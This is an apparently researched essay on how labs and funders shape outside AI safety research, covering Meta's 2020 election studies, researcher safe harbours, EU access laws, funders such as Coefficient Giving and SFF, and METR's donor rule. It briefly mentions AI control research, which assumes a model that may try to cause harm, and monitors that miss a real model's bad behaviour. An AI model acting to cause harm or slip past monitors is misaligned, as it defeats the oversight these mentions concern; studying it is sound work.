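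Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker led the academic team of 17. The founders of Social Science One, an earlier data-sharing programme with Meta, had recommended them to the company. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Stroud and Tucker could recruit anyone who had already worked with Meta through that programme. Meta had therefore arguably vetted the team in advance, although some members had criticised the company for years.

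Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was the project's independent rapporteur, or official observer. He watched more than 500 hours of meetings and did 41 interviews. He described the arrangement to Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

Meta paid for the election studies, but the academics took no money from it. This protected them from a conflict of interest but made them more dependent on Meta's researchers. Academics who work with platforms often become temporary employees so that they can handle the raw data. The academics on the election studies refused to, so only Meta's researchers could handle data on individual users. The academics checked the code and could watch over a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran it.

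The academics had the final say on study design, methods and interpretation, but Meta could refuse a study on privacy or legal grounds and wouldn't let them invent new features to test. They could study what happened when people left Facebook or saw their feed in a different order, but they couldn't build a feed meant to reduce polarisation and test whether it worked, which might have been more useful to a regulator.

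Wagner concluded that the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but he called it "independence by permission" and said it should not be a model for future collaborations. The academics were free to reach their own conclusions, but only within limits that Meta had chosen. Wagner wrote, as quoted by the University of Wisconsin-Madison, that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that affected the academics' overall independence.

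Studying something is hard when another party holds the data. In one case, a team asked Meta for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data after all, and that another team had a different kind. This may have been a misunderstanding, but former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully and were unlikely to volunteer anything. Outsiders therefore need to know what data a company records before they can ask a precise question about it.

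Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers suggested starting with experiments that changed what people saw, and told Wagner they expected these to show the smallest effects. This made practical sense because the experiments were the easiest to analyse, and the academics agreed. But the first four papers, published in July 2023 while at least 13 more were unfinished, led to headlines suggesting that Facebook wasn't to blame for America's political problems.

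Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, said the papers added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* reported that the academics disagreed with Meta's account of their results. Wagner thought Clegg had gone beyond the evidence. The academics had at least stopped Meta from releasing Clegg's statement before the papers came out.

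Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) emphasised that the outside researchers had full independence and that Meta hadn't paid them. The studies were sound and the second claim was true, but that claim gave Clegg's interpretation credibility borrowed from the same researchers who rejected it.

### A change to the feed during the experiment

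One of the first papers compared Facebook's usual algorithmic feed with a feed that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, people with the newest-first feed saw more content from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes didn't change significantly. Many readers took this to mean that Facebook's algorithm reduced misinformation.

In September 2024 a team led by Chhandak Bagchi of the University of Massachusetts Amherst challenged that reading in *Science*. Meta had made emergency changes to the algorithm around the election to slow false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi's team showed that these changes reduced misinformation in the ranked feed, which the original study used as its comparison.

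Suppose that 5 in every 100 posts in the ranked feed are normally misinformation, against 4 in the newest-first feed. Emergency measures then push misleading posts down the ranking, which reduces the ranked feed's figure to 3. The newest-first feed stays at 4 because it has no ranking to change. An experiment run during the emergency will correctly find that the ranked feed has a quarter less misinformation, even though it has a quarter more in ordinary months.

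The researchers replied that their results might have been different under a different algorithm, but they stood by their findings. That is a fair defence of the experiment, which measured the feed as it was at the time, but not of anyone who used the paper to describe Facebook's algorithm in general.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues are harsher, calling the 63 temporary measures they count secret and comparing them to fitting factories with air filters only while someone measures the pollution. They also say that the published paper didn't disclose the measures, so its reviewers couldn't take them into account. Not all of the measures were secret, since Facebook announced on 5 November 2020 that it was temporarily demoting posts that its systems flagged as possible misinformation. The company also had an obvious reason to act during a disputed election, whether or not academics were studying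 it. But readers of the paper still needed to be told which changes affected the experiment.

An AI lab could cause the same problem by updating a model or its filters halfway through Petra's study. She would need a dated record of every change, and preferably a copy of the model that the lab had agreed not to alter.

### Why labs limit access

Labs have legitimate reasons to restrict access. The first is security, because every outside tester gives thieves another way in. In May 2026, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models attacked METR's systems. At about the same time, METR had mistakenly put some sensitive model data in a database that a bug left reachable from the internet. METR found no sign that the hackers had discovered the bug. An outside security researcher reported it, and METR paid a bounty.

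Misuse is another concern. A researcher testing whether a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent sends the same prompt as someone who wants the recipe. The lab can't tell from the prompt alone which one sent it, and a version of the model without safeguards would help both.

Labs also have trade secrets. Competitors can use a model's hidden reasoning to train a cheaper imitation, and details of training methods would save them months of work.

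These reasons justify vetting people, securing the systems they use and keeping some facts confidential, but not choosing researchers by their opinions. However, a company can give a good reason for a decision it made for a bad one. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University who were collecting political adverts through volunteers' browsers. The company cited its privacy obligations under an order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. The agency wrote back that the order didn't prevent exceptions for good-faith research. Facebook may still have been sincerely worried about privacy, but it took an outside body to establish that the order hadn't required it to disable the accounts.

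### Taking decisions away from the provider

Several remedies would move some decisions out of the lab's hands. The table shows how far each goes.

| Remedy | What the lab can't decide alone | What the lab still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules with an outside appeal | Whether a researcher meets the rules | The rules, and whether the programme continues |
| Safe harbour | Whether to sue or suspend someone who tested in good faith | Which models outsiders can use |
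| Neutral host | Which researchers get access | Which models the host gets, and for how long |
| Public compute | Whether a researcher can run an open-weight model | Access to its closed models |
| Legal right of access | Whether to provide what the law covers | In practice, the completeness of what it hands over |

Published rules are the easiest to introduce. They let applicants see why a lab rejected them, and let outsiders notice if the lab makes exceptions. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues found evidence of a process for appealing against enforcement at only three of the seven companies they examined. Companies often didn't tell applicants to their access programmes that they had been turned down, and researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. Longpre and colleagues propose that companies promise not to restrict research on the grounds that it is against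 their interests, publish their decisions and reinstate researchers whom they have wrongly suspended.

An appeal is much more useful if someone outside the company decides it, which isn't the case for appeals made through OpenAI's help centre. Speed matters too, since a researcher who wins after two months may get her account back just as the lab replaces the model.

### Safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues propose two safe harbours, which are promises not to punish people who break the usual rules for a good purpose and follow agreed precautions.

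The legal safe harbour would stop a company from suing a researcher who respects users' privacy, avoids disrupting the service, reports any flaw promptly and keeps its details private for an agreed time, usually 90 days. American law gives companies at least two possible grounds for suing: the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, and a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that bans getting around technical locks.

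The technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. Without it, a company could keep its promise not to sue and still end the research by suspending the researcher's account. The company could provide this protection either by approving researchers in advance or by reviewing suspensions afterwards.

In 2024 Meta and Anthropic each reserved "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. That wording lets a company withdraw its promise just when a researcher needs it.

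Criminals might pose as researchers. The legal version addresses this risk fairly well because it protects only people who can show afterwards that they followed the rules. But a later finding of bad faith comes too late if someone has already used the model to design a weapon, so for the most dangerous tests it makes more sense to approve people first.

Labs have adopted parts of the proposal. After seeing an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its legal protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research, although Longpre and colleagues thought the scope of the protection was still unclear.

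The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to a high-risk model once it is on the market. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing or publishing, provided the evaluators follow conditions much like those above. A company can usually delay publication by no more than 30 business days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. The code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and they could lose that benefit by breaking it.

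American copyright law has changed less. Researchers petitioned for an exemption that would let them get around technical locks to study bias in AI systems, and the US Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control of their platforms rather than from the law on locks. Whether or not the Office was right, a legal safe harbour can protect people who already have access but can't give access to anyone.

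### Neutral hosts and public computers

A neutral host could decide who gets access. Under Longpre and colleagues' proposal, labs would give keys to universities, nonprofits or a government body, which would approve their own researchers. The lab could trace misuse to the host that issued the key, and the host would be responsible for it. The University of Michigan already does something similar for social media data from Meta.

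This stops the lab from choosing individual researchers, but the lab can still choose the hosts. If it works only with friendly universities, it can exclude critics without rejecting anyone by name. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a government-led programme that shares computing power and data, should help pick the hosts.

A government host doesn't solve the problem of consent, as Anthropic showed when it kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute.

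A researcher with public compute doesn't need the developer's consent if she can use an open-weight model. Once she is running the downloaded weights on a public computer, the developer can't slow her down, filter her prompts or read them. Longpre and colleagues give this as one reason so many testers worked on Meta's Llama models. Some legal conditions still apply. Llama 2's licence, for instance, ends if someone uses the model's outputs in intellectual-property litigation, but Meta couldn't remove the file from a researcher's disk.

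NAIRR began as a pilot in January 2024 and moved closer to permanence in September 2026, when the National Science Foundation funded its operations centre. Britain opened Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer with more than 5,000 advanced Nvidia chips, in 2025. Public compute can still be withdrawn, because companies including OpenAI and Microsoft could choose not to renew the credits they contributed to the NAIRR pilot, and a government can cut a budget.

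The larger limitation of public compute is that the models most worth studying are often closed. A supercomputer would not give researchers the half-trained copies of o3 that Apollo Research used, for example. Public compute therefore reduces the labs' power over research on how AI models work in general, but does very little for research on what a particular lab is about to release.

### Legal rights of access

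Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, gives independent researchers a right to obtain data that a platform does not want to share. It applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated as very large. The procedure for requesting non-public data opened in October 2025.

1. A researcher applies to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The final decision belongs to the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base, which is often Ireland.
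2. The coordinator checks that she belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, discloses her funding and can protect the data. Her project must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to children or elections, or the platform's efforts to reduce them. She must also promise to publish the results free of charge.
3. If she qualifies, the coordinator orders the platform to provide the data by a deadline.
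4. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change, on only two grounds: it doesn't have the data, or sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative, and the coordinator decides.

A platform that refuses access risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, which Article 40 also covers.

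Under this procedure, Meta could not have limited the election studies' team to academics it already knew, and a regulator would have ruled on its privacy objections. In a current project on teenagers' well-being, Meta gives data to four selected labs but doesn't let them request the posts that the teenagers saw, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues. A researcher could ask for such data under Article 40, though a coordinator would have to weigh the teenagers' privacy.

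A right to data doesn't guarantee that the data will be good. Researchers in Social Science One waited almost two years for a dataset from Meta and had published several papers before anyone discovered that the dataset left out a large share of users. Meta may have left them out by mistake, but outsiders had no other source to check the data against. Article 40 also wouldn't let researchers run experiments on the platform like those the election team ran.

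The article applies only narrowly to AI. It could cover a chatbot that the Commission designates as a very large search engine or platform. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well above the threshold, but the duties begin only after designation. Even then, the article covers data from a service, such as what users saw and how the system ranked it. It would suit a study of lonely people's conversations with a chatbot much better than a study of an unreleased model's internals.

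Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a company, and it can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk or to check compliance when the documents aren't enough. A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt an investigation by sending the Commission an alert. The company has to provide access through an API or other technical means, and the Commission can ask for source code. A company that refuses can be fined 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

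The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. They must have no ties to AI providers and must protect confidential information. A lab can't choose them, dismiss them or withdraw their access because it dislikes a result, which makes their position much stronger than METR's.

But the Commission chooses what these experts study. Petra can't use the act to get access for a study she designed, and if the Commission isn't interested in deception or loneliness, its experts won't examine them. The act also excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. A lab could argue that this exclusion covers a model it uses only internally, so an evaluator like METR still has to ask the lab's permission to study such a model.

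## Patrons and concentrated funding

Evaluators need the labs' permission to study internal models, but they can pay their staff with money from other sources. Most AI safety groups outside the labs get much of their funding from patrons.

A patron's interests usually differ from a lab's. A lab that supports Petra has a product her findings might damage. A patron who doesn't sell AI has less reason to mind which model her findings make look bad, and may hope they do this to one. But while a lab that dislikes Petra can end a study, a patron who pays most of her budget can close her group or expand it from two people to twenty.

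Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says that helping to create missing organisations is part of the funder's job. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for Resolution, the nonprofit that Geoffrey Irving and others started after leaving the UK's AI Security Institute. That is more than four times the value of the Alignment Project, which Irving's team used to run.

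Coefficient Giving's funding choices can change the field even if nobody there cares what Resolution finds. If a large funder's staff think alignment theory matters more than lonely people's use of chatbots, alignment theory will get a well-staffed institute and research on lonely users may get nothing. Drug companies had the same selection effect on heart research, but with a commercial motive that a funder like Coefficient Giving doesn't have.

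### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August.

*AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) compares this funder with the others. Many of its figures are the compiler's best guesses, and it counts some money twice because funders give to each other.

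| Funder | Main source of money | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Moskovitz and Tuna | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donors it advises | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Not stated | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |
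| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |

The bulletin's $400 million figure for Coefficient Giving covers a slightly different set of grants from the $351 million that Coefficient Giving reports. The bulletin's figures, including those for several smaller funders, total about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving's share would fall from about 72% to 56%, even though its spending would more than double.

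The OpenAI Foundation accounts for about 40% of the growth in other funders' money, so the field is becoming less dependent on one patron partly by relying more on a lab's wealth. The foundation controls OpenAI, and OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the programme that includes the foundation's AI safety grants.

Individual recipients can also become more dependent on one funder even as the field's funding becomes more varied. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest recipients to ask for more. Its staff recommended over $70 million across two years for Redwood Research, and $68 million across three years for Epoch AI, more than double its support over the previous four years. Suppose an organisation gets $1 million a year from each of five funders, and one of them raises its gift to $12 million. Losing that funder would then cut the organisation's budget by three-quarters instead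 of a fifth, and it would have to dismiss most of the people it had just hired.

Ordinary donors are unlikely to fill such a gap. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports that 2,171 people gave its public fund $1.5 million in 2025, or about $690 each. At that rate, matching the $71 million that METR raised in commitments over six months would take roughly 103,000 donors.

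Anthropic's founders may become a much larger source of funding. Fortune reported in October 2026 that each of the seven has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. At the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, a founder with a 1% stake would hold $3.8 billion and could give away about $3 billion, three times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year. The pledge names no recipients, according to the newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, so AI safety may get only a small part of the money.

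### Money that began as a lab's shares

Some people worry that donations funded by a lab's shares compromise whoever receives them, even if the lab has no part in the donation. The donor gets richer when the lab does well, and the recipient knows this and hesitates to publish something that would hurt the lab. If many donors have the same interest, groups that want to restrict the lab will grow more slowly than groups that don't, even if nobody plans it.

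A donor's financial interest in an evaluator's findings depends on whether her wealth rises and falls with the lab's value. If she owns $1 billion of a lab's shares and a critical report reduces the lab's value by 0.1%, she loses $1 million, which may be more than she gave the group that wrote the report. If she sells the shares and buys a broad mix of investments, almost all of that interest disappears. Anthropic's founders are a harder case. Fortune reported that they can give away their equity without losing control of the company, so a founder could hold very few shares and still care a great deal about what evaluators say.

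A pledge can also give the recipient a stake in an asset's price. Tallinn (2025), a co-founder of Skype, explains in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* that he had committed to give 20,000 times that year's lowest price of Ether, a cryptocurrency. That price was $2,100, so he owed $42 million, and he gave $51 million. If Ether had fallen to half that price, he would have owed $21 million. An evaluator whose patron promised it 10,000 Anthropic shares a year would have the same reason to hope that Anthropic's share price held up, whatever the patron thought of the evaluator's reports. Promising a fixed sum in dollars avoids this incentive.

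Whether researchers censor themselves depends partly on whether they know who funds them. A pooled fund can work like recipient blinding if researchers don't know that an engineer at a lab gave to it, but donors can still shift the field by funding groups they agree with.

Seven founders can agree on a plan more easily than thousands of employees, some of whom probably think their employer is reckless. But employees may still support the same projects without coordinating if they learned about AI risk from the same colleagues and take advice from the same people. Longview designs giving strategies for major donors, and Coefficient Giving is preparing for a wave of new philanthropic money. If hundreds of donors follow one adviser, an applicant the adviser rejects may have no other source of funding.

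Tallinn's record is evidence against the simplest version of this worry, because he funds work that an investor who only wanted to protect his shares would not. He led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million (Longterm Wiki, *Jaan Tallinn*). Yet his philanthropic priorities include speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches. His fund's largest recommendations in 2025 included $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

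Still, one patron with strong views can't show how hundreds of newly rich employees will behave. As their money arrives, researchers could usefully check whether groups that call for binding limits on labs grow more slowly than others with similar track records. Slower growth wouldn't be conclusive, since donors may sincerely believe such limits are a bad idea.

### METR's rule on donors

METR used to accept gifts from individual lab employees, but not from senior decision-makers, and only if these gifts made up less than half of its funding. That limit was loose, since lab employees could have provided nearly half the funding of an organisation that evaluates their employers' models. METR's *Why donate?* now says it can't accept gifts "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". Without the words "at the direction of", an employee could ask a friend or a foundation to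 pass the money on.

The rule excludes donations from lab employees, who are among the people most likely to understand METR's work and to have money to give. When METR still took these gifts, it said that its main constraint was hiring excellent researchers, and that limited funds made this harder because AI companies were offering such high pay. METR can probably afford to refuse the gifts, but a small evaluator that copied the rule might have to do without a researcher.

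Refusing gifts from lab employees reduces METR's funding by less than the total refused. An engineer whom METR turns away can donate to another safety group, and a patron who would have funded that group can give to METR instead. METR may then end up with almost as much money, and no lab employee can threaten to withdraw it.

The rule as METR states it to donors depends on where someone works, which is a rough guide to whether they have an interest in the lab.

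| Donor | Loses money if the lab's value falls? | Does the rule exclude them? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer at a lab with unsold shares | Yes | Yes |
| New employee with no shares | Very little | Yes |
| Former employee who kept their shares | Yes | No |
| Former employee who sold their shares | No | No |
| Early investor who kept their shares | Yes, perhaps billions | No |

The rule therefore bars a junior employee from giving $500 but allows an early investor to give $500,000. For example, METR lists recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its sources of support, and that fund recommended $548,000 of Tallinn's money for METR in 2025. METR also lists Schmidt Sciences, whose co-founder Eric Schmidt used to run Google, one of the four companies in METR's 2026 risk report.

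It is reasonable to treat current employees more strictly, because a lab can dismiss them, promote them and ask them what METR is like to deal with. Former employees are usually free of that pressure, although former OpenAI staff who risked losing their vested equity were not completely free of it. An early investor may have no boss at the lab but a far larger financial interest in it.

Extending the ban to everyone whose fortune came from an AI company would go too far. It could exclude Schmidt, Tallinn and Moskovitz, whose original fortune came from the company now called Meta, and leave METR with very few large donors. It would be better for METR to ask major donors what they own now. It could refuse large gifts from anyone who holds much of their wealth in one lab, accept them once the person has sold that stake, and publish the holdings of the donors it keeps. It could exempt small gifts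 from former employees, since threatening to withhold $500 would give a donor little influence over METR.

Any such rule leaves a gap for donations made through pooled funds. METR takes money from Longview's pooled funds, and a lab employee could give to one of them without mentioning METR. That is probably acceptable, because the employee can't withdraw the money from METR alone. But METR should ask the fund how much of its money comes from lab employees.

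### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides Tallinn's money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) tries to bring more than one opinion into a single patron's giving. It distributed about $2 million in its first round in 2019, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that 86% of its 2025 money went to AI. SFF calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". Mowshowitz (2024), in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, describes it from the point of view of a recommender, one of the people who evaluate applications.

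1. An organisation applies. People called speculators, whom Tallinn or an adviser to the fund has chosen, can give it a small grant straight away. In 2024, an application needed at least $10,000 from them to be sure of a place in the main round.
2. Tallinn and the fund invite the recommenders. There were twelve in 2025: six on a main track and three each on tracks for "freedom" and "fairness".
3. Each recommender estimates how much good another dollar would do at each applicant. The estimate usually falls as the applicant gets more money. A recommender might value the first $100,000 for Petra highly and see no use for a second.
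4. The recommenders discuss their estimates over several meetings and revise them.
5. Tallinn decides how much money each recommender will control.
6. Software gives the recommenders turns. At each turn, a recommender's next $1,000 goes to the applicant where that person thinks it would do the most good, given what everyone has allocated so far. This continues until the money runs out.
7. Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

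The S-process favours applicants with one enthusiastic supporter. Suppose six recommenders score applicants out of ten. One gives Petra a 10 and the others give her 0, while all six give a training programme a 5. A committee that averaged the scores would prefer the programme, 5 to 1.7. Under the S-process, Petra's supporter can fund her on the first turn without persuading anyone else.

In the round described in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), about 97% of MIRI's $1.6 million came through the three recommenders on the freedom track. An artificial recommender, which averages everyone's estimates, allocated about a tenth of the round's $34.3 million and supplied most of FAR.AI's grant. So the fund keeps some money for applicants with broad support.

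The results also show how much power Tallinn keeps. The fund had expected the freedom and fairness tracks to allocate $2 million to $4 million each, but the freedom recommenders allocated $14 million and the fairness recommenders $1.8 million. The average per recommender was $4.7 million on the freedom track, $2.5 million on the main track and $0.6 million on the fairness track. Tallinn may have had good reasons, but a recommender he found unconvincing had much less money to allocate. If Petra's only supporter had been one of those, her 10 out of 10 would have brought her little funding.

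The S-process does badly on the tests for an arm's-length intermediary, because the patron helps choose the selectors, sets their budgets and can change the result. It is meant instead to let a patron hear from people who disagree with each other without handing all the power to one foundation's staff. The fund also publishes how much each recipient got from each track, so outsiders can see where the support came from.

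In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a recommender in the 2026 round criticised the fund's execution. The recommender wrote that decisions took five months and came once a year, that nobody was responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next, and that recommenders had far too little time for the number of applications. The fund's staff replied that recommenders had to skim about 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50, and that speculators had approved over $8 million in faster grants that April and May.

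Lack of time gives an advantage to people the recommenders already know. Mowshowitz had well over 100 charities to evaluate in 2024, and was most confident when someone he trusted worked on a project or vouched for it. He admitted that this favoured insiders and that he didn't know how to prevent it. A process with twelve evaluators is therefore less diverse than it looks if they all know the same people.

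The fund also tries to make recipients less dependent on Tallinn. About 28% of its 2025 money was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. For METR, $428,000 of the $548,000 was a matching pledge. Tallinn described the matching pledges as an experiment to encourage wider fundraising, because competition for the fund's money had become intense. Matching also extends his influence by attracting other donors' money to organisations picked through his process.

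### Longer grants, endowments and recusal

A second patron helps Petra only if that patron might disagree with the first. Oliver Habryka, who built the S-process, is starting a rival called Lightcone Commons that will run four rounds a year, which could help applicants who can't wait. But some of its initial money comes from Tallinn and Moskovitz, so it adds new evaluators more than new patrons.

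Patrons can also give up some of their power over existing recipients. Most of SFF's 2025 grants were for general support, so the patron chose an organisation whose plans it knew but can't approve or reject each study. A multi-year grant further protects the recipient from a patron who dislikes a particular paper. Epoch AI can publish something that annoys Coefficient Giving in the first year of a three-year grant without having to ask for a renewal soon afterwards, though it may be more careful in the third year. Having several funders whose grants end in different years would reduce that pressure.

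An endowment gives the recipient the most independence from its funder, because the recipient invests a large sum and lives on the returns. If it can safely spend 4% a year, it needs an endowment of 25 times its annual budget. Replacing Epoch AI's new grant, worth about $22.7 million a year, would take an endowment of about $570 million. The $160 million for Resolution would pay only $6.4 million a year as an endowment, which is far too little for the large research effort Coefficient Giving wants.

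Patrons who expect powerful AI soon have a good reason not to lock up money in a permanent endowment. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so a dollar today is worth more than a dollar in two years. An endowment can also keep an organisation running long after its research has stopped being useful. A fund meant to run out after ten years is a reasonable compromise. At a 4% return, about $41 million would pay for $5 million a year over that period, a third of the cost of a permanent endowment.

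Recusal rules deal with a narrower problem, in which someone who decides on a grant has a personal tie to the applicant or to a company the applicant studies. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* points out that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic in 2025. It found no evidence that these ties had influenced any grant. Its claim that no mechanism existed to prevent such influence is too strong, because Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* covers how staff disclose and resolve conflicts, including when they investigate and recommend grants.

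However, a recusal rule can't do much about Karnofsky, since he has already left. His former colleagues may still want to avoid funding an attack on his new employer, and they can't all recuse themselves. Faster grantmaking leaves fewer people to notice this problem, because a typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator.

A patron also cannot fully recuse himself from decisions about his own money. Fortune (2020) described an early overlap between Tallinn's giving and investing, in which he gave the AI company Faculty cryptocurrency worth about $750,000 in 2018 and 2020 while his investment company owned just under 9% of Faculty. Tallinn could partially recuse himself at SFF by letting the recommenders decide on grants to any group that evaluates Anthropic, with equal budgets and no final adjustment from him. That would cover METR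 and SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety practices. The fund recommended $311,000 for SaferAI in 2025.

### The case for opinionated patrons

Patrons can reply that AI safety would barely exist as a field outside the labs if it had waited for committees. A committee that must agree tends to choose projects nobody dislikes, while a patron can back a strange idea because one knowledgeable person believes in it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) was set up to back ideas in this way. According to its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*, the fund's process favours work that at least one recommender is excited about over work that everyone likes.

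Coefficient Giving credits Redwood Research with pioneering AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Coefficient Giving also provided $10 million for an institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after first speaking with its founder, the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman. Applicants to the Alignment Project waited months for far smaller grants.

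Patrons have also supported methods that the labs neglected. ARM Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* argued that labs preferred research suited to their strengths, such as tests on large models, and neglected alignment theory and close study of small models' internals. It added that labs had later adopted some methods developed outside them, and that outside researchers might find it easier to say when a lab was acting irresponsibly. ARM Fund has an interest in this argument because it raises money for such research, but Strauss and colleagues also found that labs and universities concentrate on different safety topics.

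This record is hard to judge because nobody has a list of the good ideas that patrons turned down. Even Mowshowitz, a sympathetic insider, thought recommenders still took too few risks, and found it hard to back abstract mathematics on the small chance that it would matter enormously.

The defence was also stronger when the sums were small. In 2019, a patron with $2 million and unusual opinions could fund research that nobody else would, and did little harm if he was wrong. A funder that commits $1 billion a year affects which jobs exist, what researchers earn and which questions students think are worth studying. If it is wrong about what matters, a large part of the field will probably make the same mistake.

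## Arguments for provider involvement and for refusing support

Intermediaries, blind allocation and publication guarantees let researchers use a provider's resources while limiting its power over the research. Some people think labs should be more involved than this allows, because they know which problems matter. Others think that anyone who is supposed to hold a company to account should take nothing from it, even with these safeguards.

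### The case for letting labs help choose

The argument for involving labs starts from the premise that safety research may not make AI systems any safer if no developer uses it.

1. Labs see problems in their systems that outsiders can't see.
2. Research that ignores real systems is often useless.
3. Developers are more likely to use research that their own staff helped to plan.
4. So a safety project will usually do more good if a lab helps choose it.

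Labs see more than outsiders do. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite Meta's finding that "eating disorder adjacent" content made up 10.5% of the feeds of teenagers with body-image problems, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. An outsider without access to those feeds couldn't have measured this, and might not have thought to ask.

A company that knows about a problem may not want anyone to study it. Meta does not give the academics in its well-being project the posts that teenagers saw. Four Meta employees also told the US Congress that company lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, such as data about children using virtual-reality headsets. Meta responded that any deletions of data were to protect children's privacy. A lab's advice is therefore more useful on problems it wants to solve than on problems it doesn't want studied.

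The second premise is partly right. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes a way research can go wrong when it is too far from real systems. A monitor trained to find warning signs in a model's internal signals may miss an actual model's bad behaviour if the examples it was trained on were invented. An engineer who has run such monitors could warn Petra about this before she spends a year on one.

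However, studying real systems doesn't always require a lab's help. Anthropic's job advertisement for its 2026 fellowship says that fellows mainly use open-source models and public APIs. Petra could run many of the same experiments with a grant from any funder.

Research that seems detached from today's systems can also prove the most valuable. When OpenAI explained its grant to the Alignment Project, it argued for supporting work that would still matter if today's dominant methods stop working as models grow. A lab that picked only projects its engineers could use this year would miss that work.

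The evidence for the third premise is mostly anecdotal. An Anthropic fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks after seeing only a handful of attacks, and Anthropic calls this work a key component of the safeguards on some of its models. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of industry influence, agree that collaboration is a powerful way to get academic ideas into products. Industry-funded AI papers are also cited more, according to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, but citations measure attention from other researchers rather than changes in what developers do.

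Labs have also adopted methods that outsiders developed without them, so joint planning isn't necessary for adoption. And adoption by labs is a poor measure of the value of some research. If a researcher finds that a lab should withdraw a product, a regulator or a parent might act on the finding even if the lab ignores it.

### Fellowships that labs run

Fellowships give labs about as much involvement in outsiders' research as they can have without employing them. When Anthropic announced its fellowship in 2024, it said that earlier collaborations had sped up progress towards "our AI safety priorities". It also said that safe AI needed a diversity of perspectives. These aims can conflict, since a fellow with a different perspective may not share Anthropic's priorities.

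Fellows choose from ideas that Anthropic's mentors pitch, so the mentors set the range of topics. The areas include AI security, AI control, the study of models' internals, and model welfare. A fellow who wants to study whether chatbots make lonely people lonelier needs a mentor interested in that question.

OpenAI's Safety Fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, has a broader list of priorities, including ethics, privacy, severe misuse and the oversight of AI agents. OpenAI invited social scientists as well as computer scientists to apply. Fellows work closely with OpenAI mentors, but OpenAI doesn't specify in its announcement whether the mentor or the fellow has the final say on a project.

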